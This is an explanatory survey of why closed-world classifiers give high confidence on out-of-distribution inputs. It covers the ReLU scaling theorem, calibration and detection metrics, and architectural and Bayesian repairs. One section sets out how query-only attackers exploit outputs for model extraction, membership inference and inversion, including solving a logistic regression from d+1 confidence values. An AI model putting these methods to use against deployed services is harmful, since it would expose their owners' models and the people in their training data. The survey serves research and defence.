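# Overconfidence of closed-world classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs, and what attackers can learn from it

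## Closed-world classifiers, confidence and what an outside attacker can see

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one class from a list. Most classifiers rely on the closed-world assumption, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes as the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes it as the assumption that the designers know every class in advance.

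The assumption often fails once a classifier is in use. People upload selfies to a food-recognition app, and a car's camera films objects that appear in no training set. A closed-world classifier still returns one of its classes, often with high confidence, so the user can't tell from the answer that it is meaningless. An attacker who can only send inputs and read answers might also use this behaviour to copy the model, find out whose data it was trained on, or learn what its classes look like.

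An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of OOD input. Under covariate shift, the input looks unfamiliar but still has a right answer, such as a charcoal sketch of a dog shown to a classifier trained on photographs. Under semantic shift, none of the classifier's labels is correct, such as when an animal classifier is shown a house number. Most research on OOD inputs concerns semantic shift, the harder case.

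### From raw scores to probabilities

The assumption enters the model before training starts, when the designer fixes a list of K classes. For each input the network computes K raw scores, also called logits, one per class. A final step called softmax turns the score z(k) of each class into a probability:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / (exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K)))

The K probabilities always sum to one. The largest of them is the model's confidence.

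A classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse might give a photograph of a cat the scores 4, 2 and 1 (all the numbers in this example are invented). Softmax takes the exponentials of the scores, 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each by their sum, 64.7, which gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The digits in a photograph of a house number might happen to activate a few of the features that the network uses for dogs, producing the scores 0.5, 3 and −1. Softmax then gives 0.909 to dog, 0.075 to cat and the rest to horse, so the classifier is more confident about the house number than about the cat.

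Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so lowering them all equally doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting 6.5 from each score would give the house number −6, −3.5 and −7.5, which suggest little resemblance to any class, but the probabilities would stay the same because the common factor cancels in the division. No combination of the three outputs means "none of these". The closest is an even split, 1/3 for each class, but an animal that looked equally like a cat, a dog and a horse would get that result too.

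Training does not correct this. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. For the cat above, the loss is 0.17. If training raises the cat score from 4 to 8, the probability rises to 0.997 and the loss drops to 0.003, although the answer was already right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Every term in the average comes from an example of one of the K classes, so the objective does not directly constrain the model's output on the house number.

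A classifier can split its confidence evenly across classes on an OOD input, but this would be something of an accident. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain that near-uniform outputs are uncommon because the exponential in softmax magnifies small differences between scores. Their handwritten-digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise. Bendale and Boult observed that softmax also doesn't limit high confidence to inputs near the training data, and later proofs made this precise for common networks.

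*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) traces the problem to any method that divides the whole input space among the known classes, not only softmax. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, separates two classes with a flat boundary. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with dogs on one side and frogs and birds on the other. A raccoon that falls on the dog side is classified as a dog, however far it lies from every dog in the training set.

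### Two meanings of overconfidence

On in-distribution inputs, overconfidence is a gap between confidence and accuracy. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct, and a model for which this holds at every level of confidence is perfectly calibrated. A finite test set cannot settle the matter at every level, so researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin, conf(b), with the share of correct answers, acc(b). The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

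ECE = sum over bins b of (n(b) / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose 100 test images fall into two bins. The lower bin holds 20 images with an average confidence of 0.45, and the model gets 8 of them right, an accuracy of 0.40. The upper bin holds 80 images with an average confidence of 0.95, and the model gets 64 of them right, an accuracy of 0.80. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.13. Underconfidence also raises the ECE, because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap.

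Guo and colleagues used this measure to show that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was far more confident than it was accurate, while a five-layer design from 1998 was close to calibrated. That result is now dated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer model families before and after temperature scaling, the simple fix that Guo and colleagues had recommended. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one constant T, chosen to fit held-out data, before softmax. It changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

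A softmax classifier with K classes cannot be strictly calibrated on OOD inputs. No class is correct, so its accuracy is zero, but its confidence is always at least 1/K. Two weaker standards are still possible: that its confidence is close to 1/K, or that it is at least lower than on familiar inputs.

Good calibration on test data doesn't show how a classifier will behave on out-of-distribution inputs. Two classifiers can give identical outputs on every in-distribution input, even if one splits its probability evenly on house numbers and the other calls them dogs with 0.99 confidence. Their ECE is the same because it is computed on test data that contains no house numbers. Guo and colleagues say that their calibration methods assume the training, validation and test data all come from one distribution. In the three-class example, temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers confidence on the cat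 from 0.84 to 0.63 and on the house number from 0.91 to 0.70, so the classifier is still more confident on the house number.

A model can also separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones without being well calibrated or spreading its confidence evenly across classes on the unfamiliar ones. If it reports 0.99 on every familiar input and 0.90 on every unfamiliar one, it might be badly calibrated and far from an even split, but a threshold at 0.95 would still separate the two groups perfectly. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence was misleading by itself but usually lower on OOD inputs than on familiar ones, which makes it usable as a detection score.

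### AUROC and FPR95

Two measures describe how well a score separates the groups. The table gives invented confidences for 20 in-distribution and 10 OOD inputs.

| Confidence | In-distribution inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 4 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Pairing each of the 20 in-distribution inputs with each of the 10 OOD inputs gives 200 pairs. The ten in-distribution inputs at 0.99 score higher in all 100 of their pairs, the five at 0.90 in 45 of 50, the four at 0.70 in 28 of 40, and the one at 0.50 in 4 of 10. The total is 177 of 200 pairs, an AUROC of 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

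FPR95 is the fraction of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. A threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs and three of the ten OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 0.30. A lower FPR95 is better.

Both figures depend only on the order of the scores. The AUROC is respectable even though the OOD inputs in the table have an average confidence of about 0.6, six times the 0.1 that an even split across ten classes would give. The two figures also don't reflect how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, the cut-off above catches 70 of them but also rejects 495 ordinary inputs, so about seven in eight rejections are false alarms.

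### Classifiers that can answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition drops the closed-world assumption. A classifier trained on K classes also receives inputs from other classes, and must classify the known ones and reject the rest. Scheirer and colleagues gave the task its first formal definition. They argue that a classifier should not always return the most likely class, because far from the training data there is no good basis for any label. They call the risk of labelling such regions open space risk. In the simplest version, the open space risk for "dog" is the fraction, by volume, of the space labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. An open-set method minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary error on the training data.

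Bendale and Boult brought the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, a replacement for softmax. For each class, OpenMax averages the raw scores of the training images that the network classified correctly, then fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances between those images' scores and the average. When a new input lies unusually far from the averages of its highest-scoring classes, OpenMax moves part of their scores to an extra "unknown" class and computes probabilities over all the classes, including the extra one. Bendale and Boult tested it with AlexNet, an image network with 1,000 classes, on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the known classes, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 fooling images (pictures meaningless to people that the network labels with near certainty). OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold, and 9,847 more than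 the plain network. It was weakest on unknown classes that closely resemble a known one.

Boult and colleagues argue in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) that rejecting low-confidence answers is not enough because "uncertain is not unknown", since an unfamiliar input need not produce an uncertain answer. They also judged the open-set methods of the time, including OpenMax's successors, insufficient for deep networks. Vaze, Han and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary classifiers in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). They found that a classifier's ability to decide "none of the above" improves closely with its accuracy on the known classes. They got strong results by scoring each input with its largest raw score, which preserves the overall level that softmax discards.

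### What an attacker can see, and want

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines query access as the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions. A black-box attacker has little or nothing beyond query access, and does not have the model's weights, code or training data. The term is sometimes used for attackers who have more than this. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes its setting as black-box, but its attacker either knows the model's architecture and training algorithm or can train models on the same commercial service.

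How much each query yields depends on what the service returns. The minimum is the hard label, the name of the top class. Some services add the probabilities of the top few classes, and others return the full vector, the soft label. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, show how much can hang on this. In a logistic regression, a simple two-class model with d input features, the confidence p satisfies

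ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

where x is the input and the d weights w and the constant β are the secret. Each query with an exact confidence value gives one linear equation, so d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for the whole model. When the service returned only labels, their attacks on more complex models needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Returning fewer of a classifier's outputs does not always reduce leakage by much. Shokri and colleagues tried to tell which shopping records had been in the training data of a 100-class model. They were right 92% of the time when they saw all 100 probabilities, and equally often when they saw only the top three. Their accuracy was 89% with only the top probability and 66% with only the label. Guessing would give 50%.

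An attacker may want to copy the model's function. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model under attack, called the victim, and trains a copy on its outputs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish two measures of success. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy gets right, and fidelity is the share on which its output matches the victim's, including the victim's mistakes. They also sort attackers by the data they hold, which may be data from the victim's own distribution, related images, unrelated images, or no real data. An attacker with only unrelated images depends entirely on what the victim returns for OOD inputs.

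Attackers can also target the training set. They use membership inference to try to determine whether a given record was in it. This alone can be damaging. If a model was trained on patients with one disease, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. Model inversion reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like, though NIST notes that it does not directly recover actual training examples. Property inference estimates the make-up of the training data, such as the fraction of records with some sensitive attribute.

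For all of these, the level of confidence doesn't determine how much information the output carries. A classifier that answered every OOD query with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, always in that order, would be wildly overconfident, but an attacker would learn nothing about how it treats one such input differently from another. Low-confidence outputs can still carry a lot of information. Softmax with a temperature of 100 turns the cat's scores of 4, 2 and 1 into 0.3389, 0.3322 and 0.3289, almost an even split. Yet the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.02, and multiplying by 100 recovers the original difference of 2 between the scores. An attacker who does not know the temperature still gets the differences up to a constant factor.

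Losing digits destroys that information. The three probabilities all become 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place. Very high confidence can have the same effect, since 0.9990, 0.0009 and 0.0001 round to 1, 0 and 0. Even then, the attacker still sees the label and may not need the digits. In the shopping-record experiment, rounding to one decimal place lowered the attacker's accuracy by only three percentage points, and flattening the output with a temperature of 20 lowered it by eight.

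## Why confidence can rise without limit far from the training data

Softmax turns a large gap between scores into high confidence. In ReLU networks, a very common family, that gap can grow without limit on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

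*Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) showed a small version of the effect before the proof. The image classifier VGG-16 gave one photograph a confidence of 0.925. Multiplying every pixel value by 1.3 raised the confidence to 0.969, and multiplying by 0.7 lowered it to 0.879, although only the brightness had changed.

### Networks made of flat pieces

The theorem concerns networks built from weighted sums and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called a bias, and applies ReLU to the total. The unit is on when it outputs the total unchanged and off when it outputs zero.

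Once it is settled which units are on, only weighted sums of weighted sums remain. Each class score is then an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

V is a matrix with one row per class, and the vector a holds one constant per class. Row v(k) gives the rate at which the score of class k changes with the input.

Moving the input far enough turns some units on or off, which changes V and a. The network therefore divides the input space into regions and is affine within each. The number of regions is finite because a finite number of units has a finite number of on-off patterns. Each region is convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this structure, so the theorem applies to many standard image classifiers.

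### The theorem and its proof

If V has no two identical rows in any region, then for all inputs x except a set of zero volume, the softmax probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

Multiplying x by a growing α moves it outward along a ray. The ray can't leave a region and return to it, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

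In that last region the score of class k is α(v(k)·x) + a(k). Let k* be the class with the largest v(k)·x. Its lead over any other class j is

f(k*) − f(j) = α(v(k*) − v(j))·x + a(k*) − a(j)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the constants stay where they are, so the lead eventually exceeds any given number. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f(k*)) gives

p(k*) = 1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ k* of exp(−(f(k*) − f(j))))

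Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, which leaves 1.

The condition on the rows rules out ties, in which two scores grow at the same rate. With scores of 0.5x and 0.5x + 1, for example, the gap is always 1 and the confidence stays at 0.73 however large x becomes. The proof only needs the steepest score to be untied, which is slightly weaker than what the theorem assumes. Confidence also stays constant in a region where every unit of some layer is off, because the output there is constant. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network having such ties in all its outer regions, and they knew of no way to force them during training.

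The argument does not depend on the training data or on how well the network has learned its task. It also does not give the distance at which confidence becomes high, or any reason to think the predicted class is related to the input. For membership inference, this means that a model can give near-certain predictions for an unlimited number of inputs it never trained on.

### A worked example

In an invented example, two classes have scores 0.5x and 0.2x + 1 in the last region, where x is a single positive number. The first score minus the second is 0.3x − 1, so the first class's probability rises from about 0.33 at x = 1 to 0.88 at x = 10 and over 0.999999 at x = 50.

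Confidence falls along part of the ray before it rises. At x = 1 the second class has a probability of 0.67, the two classes tie near x = 3.3, and the first class is more probable after that. The 2017 paper concluded that a larger input always produces higher confidence, which is too strong because the theorem covers only inputs far enough along the ray.

Temperature scaling moves the effect farther from the training data but doesn't remove it. A temperature of 10 divides the lead by 10, which lowers the probability at x = 50 to about 0.80. But at x = 470 the divided lead is 14, the same as the original lead at x = 50, so the probability is again over 0.999999. Hein and colleagues point out that neither temperature scaling nor rejecting low-confidence answers can catch these inputs.

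The same simplicity could help an attacker. Inside a single region, a two-class ReLU network is a logistic regression, a type of model that Tramèr and colleagues recovered exactly from d + 1 confidence values. An attacker who could keep all the queries inside one outer region could solve for the network's behaviour there, but not elsewhere. The service would have to return enough digits of each confidence value, since at x = 50 the second class has a probability below one in a million.

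*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some of the input's numbers are scaled, such as the time since a patient's first visit. The fixed numbers can be folded into the first layer's biases. This leaves an ordinary ReLU network that takes only the scaled numbers, so the original theorem applies to it.

### Classifiers whose confidence fades with distance

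High confidence far from the data is not a property of all classifiers. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by its closeness to stored training points x(l):

f(k) = sum over l of c(k, l) × exp(−γ‖x − x(l)‖²)

Each term is a bump centred on a training point, γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and c(k, l) is the weight that class k gives to point l. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the class scores are also close to zero and softmax assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities.

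Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training point. For two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the points, and let C be the largest such total for any pair. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(C / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound gives r ≥ 2.64. Beyond that distance, every class gets a confidence between 0.09 and 0.11. At the time, Hein and colleagues called proving a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

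### Images can't be scaled forever

Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so an image can't be scaled up without limit and the theorem doesn't apply directly. To test whether the effect still mattered within this range, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of random noise for each network and searched for the smallest scaling factor of at least 1 that gave each image 99.9% confidence. They then returned the scaled images to the valid range and counted how many still had confidence above 95%.

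The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100. The table also includes networks that the researchers trained to give low confidence on noise, even after an adversary had adjusted the noise.

| Training data | Median factor, ordinary training | Above 95% after return to valid range | Median factor, noise training | Above 95% after return to valid range |
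|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

The search always succeeded, as the theorem predicts, even for the networks with noise training. The results after returning the images to the valid range are more surprising, because the theorem does not predict them. This step lowers every value above 1 to 1. At a factor of 8.1, it changes about 88% of the values in uniform noise, leaving an almost entirely saturated image. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still gave nearly all these images more than 95% confidence, and anyone with query access could have sent them.

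On more natural inputs, confidence often falls as the inputs get further from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied image and text models on eight datasets under shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. The more easily a small separate model could tell the shifted data from the training data, the closer the classifiers' outputs came to the class frequencies in the training set. When the classes were equally common, the outputs therefore moved toward equal probabilities for every class.

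Kang and colleagues propose that the weights of later layers respond mostly to the few directions that features of training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input's features overlap less with those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Both findings can be true of the same network. Scaling an input makes its features larger, while many natural shifts make them smaller. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of length at most 1, so it does not apply to the outer regions. The shifts they tested also mostly changed the appearance of known classes rather than introducing unknown ones, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. The theorem shows that inputs with extreme confidence always exist, but how often ordinary unfamiliar images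 produce it has to be measured.

### Repairs that change the architecture

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave the first repair with a proof. Their model estimates two densities, one for in-distribution inputs and one for a large collection of unrelated images, and uses them to mix the classifier's answer with an even split:

p(k) = (q(k) × d(in) + (1/K) × d(out)) / (d(in) + d(out))

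Here q(k) is the ordinary softmax output, and d(in) and d(out) are the two densities at the input. Each density is a sum of Gaussian bumps, and the proof requires all the bumps for unrelated images to be wider than those for the training data. Far from the training data, the narrower bumps fade faster, so the output approaches an even split across the classes. The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/K. The mixing never changes the predicted class, because it preserves the order of the probabilities.

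Gaussian densities are a crude description of photographs. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein note in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021) that the earlier method gives no useful guarantee for unfamiliar images close to the training data. They replaced the densities with a small network that scores how familiar an input looks, and forced all the weights in its final layer to be negative. The features entering that layer are ReLU outputs and can't be negative, so if any of them keeps growing, the familiarity score falls without limit and the classifier's output approaches equal probabilities for all classes. The guarantee holds only if at least one feature keeps growing, which they found in every case they checked. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

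Another approach adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. A plain extra class is not enough, because its score is affine in the outer regions like all the others, and the theorem then gives near-certainty to whichever class is steepest. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, compute the extra score from the squares of the features in the last hidden layer. If g(i) is the value of feature i,

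f(extra) = sum over i of w(i) × g(i)² + b, with every w(i) > 0

The ordinary scores are weighted sums of the features themselves. For an ordinary class to approach probability 1 far from the training data, its lead over every other class, including the extra one, would have to grow without limit. The extra score never falls below b, because its squares have positive weights, so the ordinary score would itself have to grow without limit. Some feature would then have to grow without limit too, and its square in the extra score would eventually outweigh any weighted sum of the features. The ordinary class would lose its lead, so its probability cannot approach 1.

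This first guarantee holds for any network, but it rules out only a limit of exactly 1. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove the stronger result that the extra class gets the highest score for almost every input once the scaling factor is large enough.

The distance at which that happens is left open. If the extra score in the earlier example is 0.01x² − 2, the first class still has a probability of 0.999 at x = 30, and the extra class does not overtake it until about x = 54.

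Rashid and colleagues scaled random noise by 10,000. On this noise, ordinary networks had an FPR95 between 99.4% and 100% across all five training sets, and the new method had 0%. On realistic unfamiliar images, the new method lowered the FPR95 for CIFAR-10 from 51.1% to 6.0%, but adding a plain extra class lowered it to 5.7%. Both methods used 300,000 unrelated images in training, and this probably explains most of the gain on realistic inputs, rather than the squared score.

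These repairs share the assumption that a distant input has no good answer, which isn't always true. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examines a function that repeats at regular intervals. In a region outside the training range, the training data and the repeating rule together determined the answers to 56.3% of the queries, and those queries were on average farther from the data than the rest. The example is small and artificial, but the same difficulty arises with a brightened photograph of a dog, which is farther from the training data in pixel space but still shows a dog.

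### Averaging over uncertain weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, and the resulting predictions ignore any uncertainty about those weights. A Bayesian method instead averages the predictions of many sets of weights that fit the data. Far from the data, these predictions differ, which pulls the average towards equal probability for every class.

The Laplace approximation does this with little computation for an already trained network. It places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, wide in directions where changing them hardly affects the training loss and narrow where the loss rises steeply. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that applying it to the last layer alone is enough to keep a two-class network's confidence from reaching 1.

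With two classes, let m be the lead of one class at the trained weights and v the variance of that lead under the Gaussian. The averaged probability is approximately

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

In an outer region, the lead m grows in proportion to the scaling factor. Its standard deviation √v grows at the same rate, because the features multiplying the uncertain weights do too. The two growth rates cancel, so z approaches a constant. Dividing m by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the predicted class stays the same.

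The constant can still be large. If the standard deviation in the earlier example is 0.2x, confidence levels off at 0.92, well above the even split of 0.5.

In two-class tests with noise scaled by 100, the last-layer method cut average confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% for a CIFAR-10 network and from 100% to 67.5% for an MNIST network. It also lowered the MNIST network's confidence on ordinary test digits from 99.9% to 79.4%.

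The theorem does not cover more than two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. At a scale of 2,000, average confidence on noise fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but stayed at 99.9% for MNIST. A computationally heavier version that treats all the layers as uncertain lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%. Kristiadi and colleagues read the multi-class results as confirming their analysis, but the MNIST failure shows that the last-layer guarantee does not automatically extend to more than two classes.

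In a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) close much of this gap by adding a random function with an average of zero to each score, which needs no retraining. The function's variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the scaling factor. The lead grows only in proportion to the factor, so z shrinks to zero. They prove that confidence tends to exactly 1/K for any number of classes, although the proof relies on approximations to the averaged prediction, including an extension of the formula above.

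The next table follows the first class's probability in the two-class example under each method. The last column adds 0.001x³ to the variance.

| x | No repair | Temperature 10 | Squared extra class | Laplace | Laplace with cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 50 | >0.999999 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 500 | >0.999999 | >0.999999 | <0.000001 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

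### Normalisation layers and transformers

Many networks include layers that rescale their features, and the type of rescaling affects whether confidence can tend to 1. After training, batch normalisation subtracts and divides by fixed numbers computed from the training data. This step is affine, so a ReLU network with batch normalisation is still affine in each region and the theorem still applies. Layer normalisation computes its numbers separately for each input, so every input's features have the same average and spread. Rashid and colleagues note that everything after such a layer stays bounded, so confidence can't tend to 1. This assumes that no connection carries unnormalised features around the layer to the output.

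Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. If such a network has at least one layer normalisation anywhere in it, its expected output stays within a finite bound for every input, however far from the training data. Without one, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. In small experiments with finite networks, a ReLU network's output continued the trend at the edge of its training data in a straight line, while the outputs of versions with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

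The result is for regression with squared error and averages over random starting weights, so it does not directly bound a classifier's confidence. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the bound depends on training, because some of the weight settings that fit the data equally well produce arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation.

Their analysis extends to most popular activation functions, including GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't cover GELU because GELU isn't piecewise linear. But GELU behaves almost exactly like ReLU for large inputs, so there is no reason to expect that switching to it would stop the growth.

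The theorem doesn't cover transformers either. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights computed from that same input, so the network isn't piecewise affine. Most transformers also use layer normalisation or a close variant, which breaks the same condition. For text models, scaling the input makes little sense, since the input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list.

Image transformers take numerical inputs, which can grow in scale. Layer normalisation cancels any factor that multiplies its whole input, and *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) found experimentally that a model made only of normalised attention blocks easily became insensitive to scale, apart from a small error due to a bias at the input. In a full transformer, the residual connections, which carry each block's input past the block, add further sensitivity to scale. The trained model partly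 compensated by making the attention outputs larger than the features that bypassed attention.

If the last step before the scores is a normalisation layer, the scores have a hard limit. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how the layer's learned scale and shift help set that limit in transformers that predict numbers rather than classes. But a limit on the scores does not guarantee that a classifier will split its confidence evenly across classes on an unfamiliar input. With two classes, confidence exceeds 0.999999 when one score is 14 higher than the other, and normalisation alone does not keep the gap below 14.

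## How confident classifiers are on unfamiliar inputs in practice

Classifiers are usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones when nobody has scaled up or tuned the inputs to raise confidence, but the drop is often modest. For inputs outside their known classes, many image classifiers still have several times the confidence they would have if they split probability evenly among those classes. Their confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs can also overlap so much that no threshold separates the two groups well.

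### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel set up the test that most later work follows. They trained a classifier normally, recorded its confidence on its own test set and on inputs from another source, and measured how well confidence alone separated the two groups. The method needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers still use it as the baseline for new detectors, usually calling it maximum softmax probability.

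The digit classifier was a three-layer network trained on MNIST, and the photograph classifiers were 40-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence | Even split | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 86% | 10% | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Typeface characters | 92% | 10% | 0.85 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 10% | 0.90 |
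| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 10% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 10% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 1% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 1% | 0.88 |

The digit classifier averaged 86% confidence on handwritten characters that were not digits. Its confidence still separated digits from these characters with an AUROC of 0.96, because it was even more confident on real digits. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 72% confidence on scenes, less than the 80% it averaged on test images it misclassified.

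Results on text varied more. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroups averaged 65% confidence on posts from five groups left out of training, with an AUROC of 0.75. A part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles averaged 81% confidence on tweets and 93% on weblogs, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.61. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data. The tagger's labels also still apply to words in weblogs, so much of that 93% confidence may be justified. The newsgroup posts are a clearer test of overconfidence because none of the 15 labels was right for them.

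### Lower confidence, but too much overlap

Hein and colleagues measured ordinary networks as a baseline for their own training method. They trained all of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights known to reduce overconfidence. Half of their noise images were shuffled training images and half were uniform random pixels, and they smoothed all of them to look less grainy.

| Training data | Inputs | Average confidence | AUROC | FPR95 |
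|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Own test images | 0.991 | – | – |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.883 | 37.4% |
| MNIST | Smoothed noise | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Own test images | 0.949 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.856 | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Own test images | 0.751 | – | – |
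| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.570 | 0.710 | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 0.614 | 0.672 | 92.8% |

The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 15 percentage points lower on house numbers than on its own test images. This difference is too small to be much use for filtering out unfamiliar inputs. If a service refused queries below a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it would still have answered 78% of the house numbers.

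The network's own mistakes explain part of this. It misclassified 8.9% of its test images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them must include some misclassified ones, which tend to have low confidence. The CIFAR-100 network misclassified 32%, so accepting 95% of its test images meant accepting wrong answers on at least 27% of the whole test set. Its threshold was therefore low, and most house numbers cleared it even though their average confidence was only 0.57. The MNIST network misclassified only 0.5% of its test images, so its threshold could be high.

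Results on noise depend on the network and on the kind of noise. Smoothed noise got the lowest confidence in the MNIST rows above and the highest of any unfamiliar input in the CIFAR-10 rows. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found unsmoothed Gaussian noise easy to separate from CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.97. Their result is only loosely comparable with those above because their network was also more accurate.

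### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang and colleagues found a more reassuring drift in outputs towards the class frequencies. This is an example of a broader pattern in which outputs move towards the best constant guess, which is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

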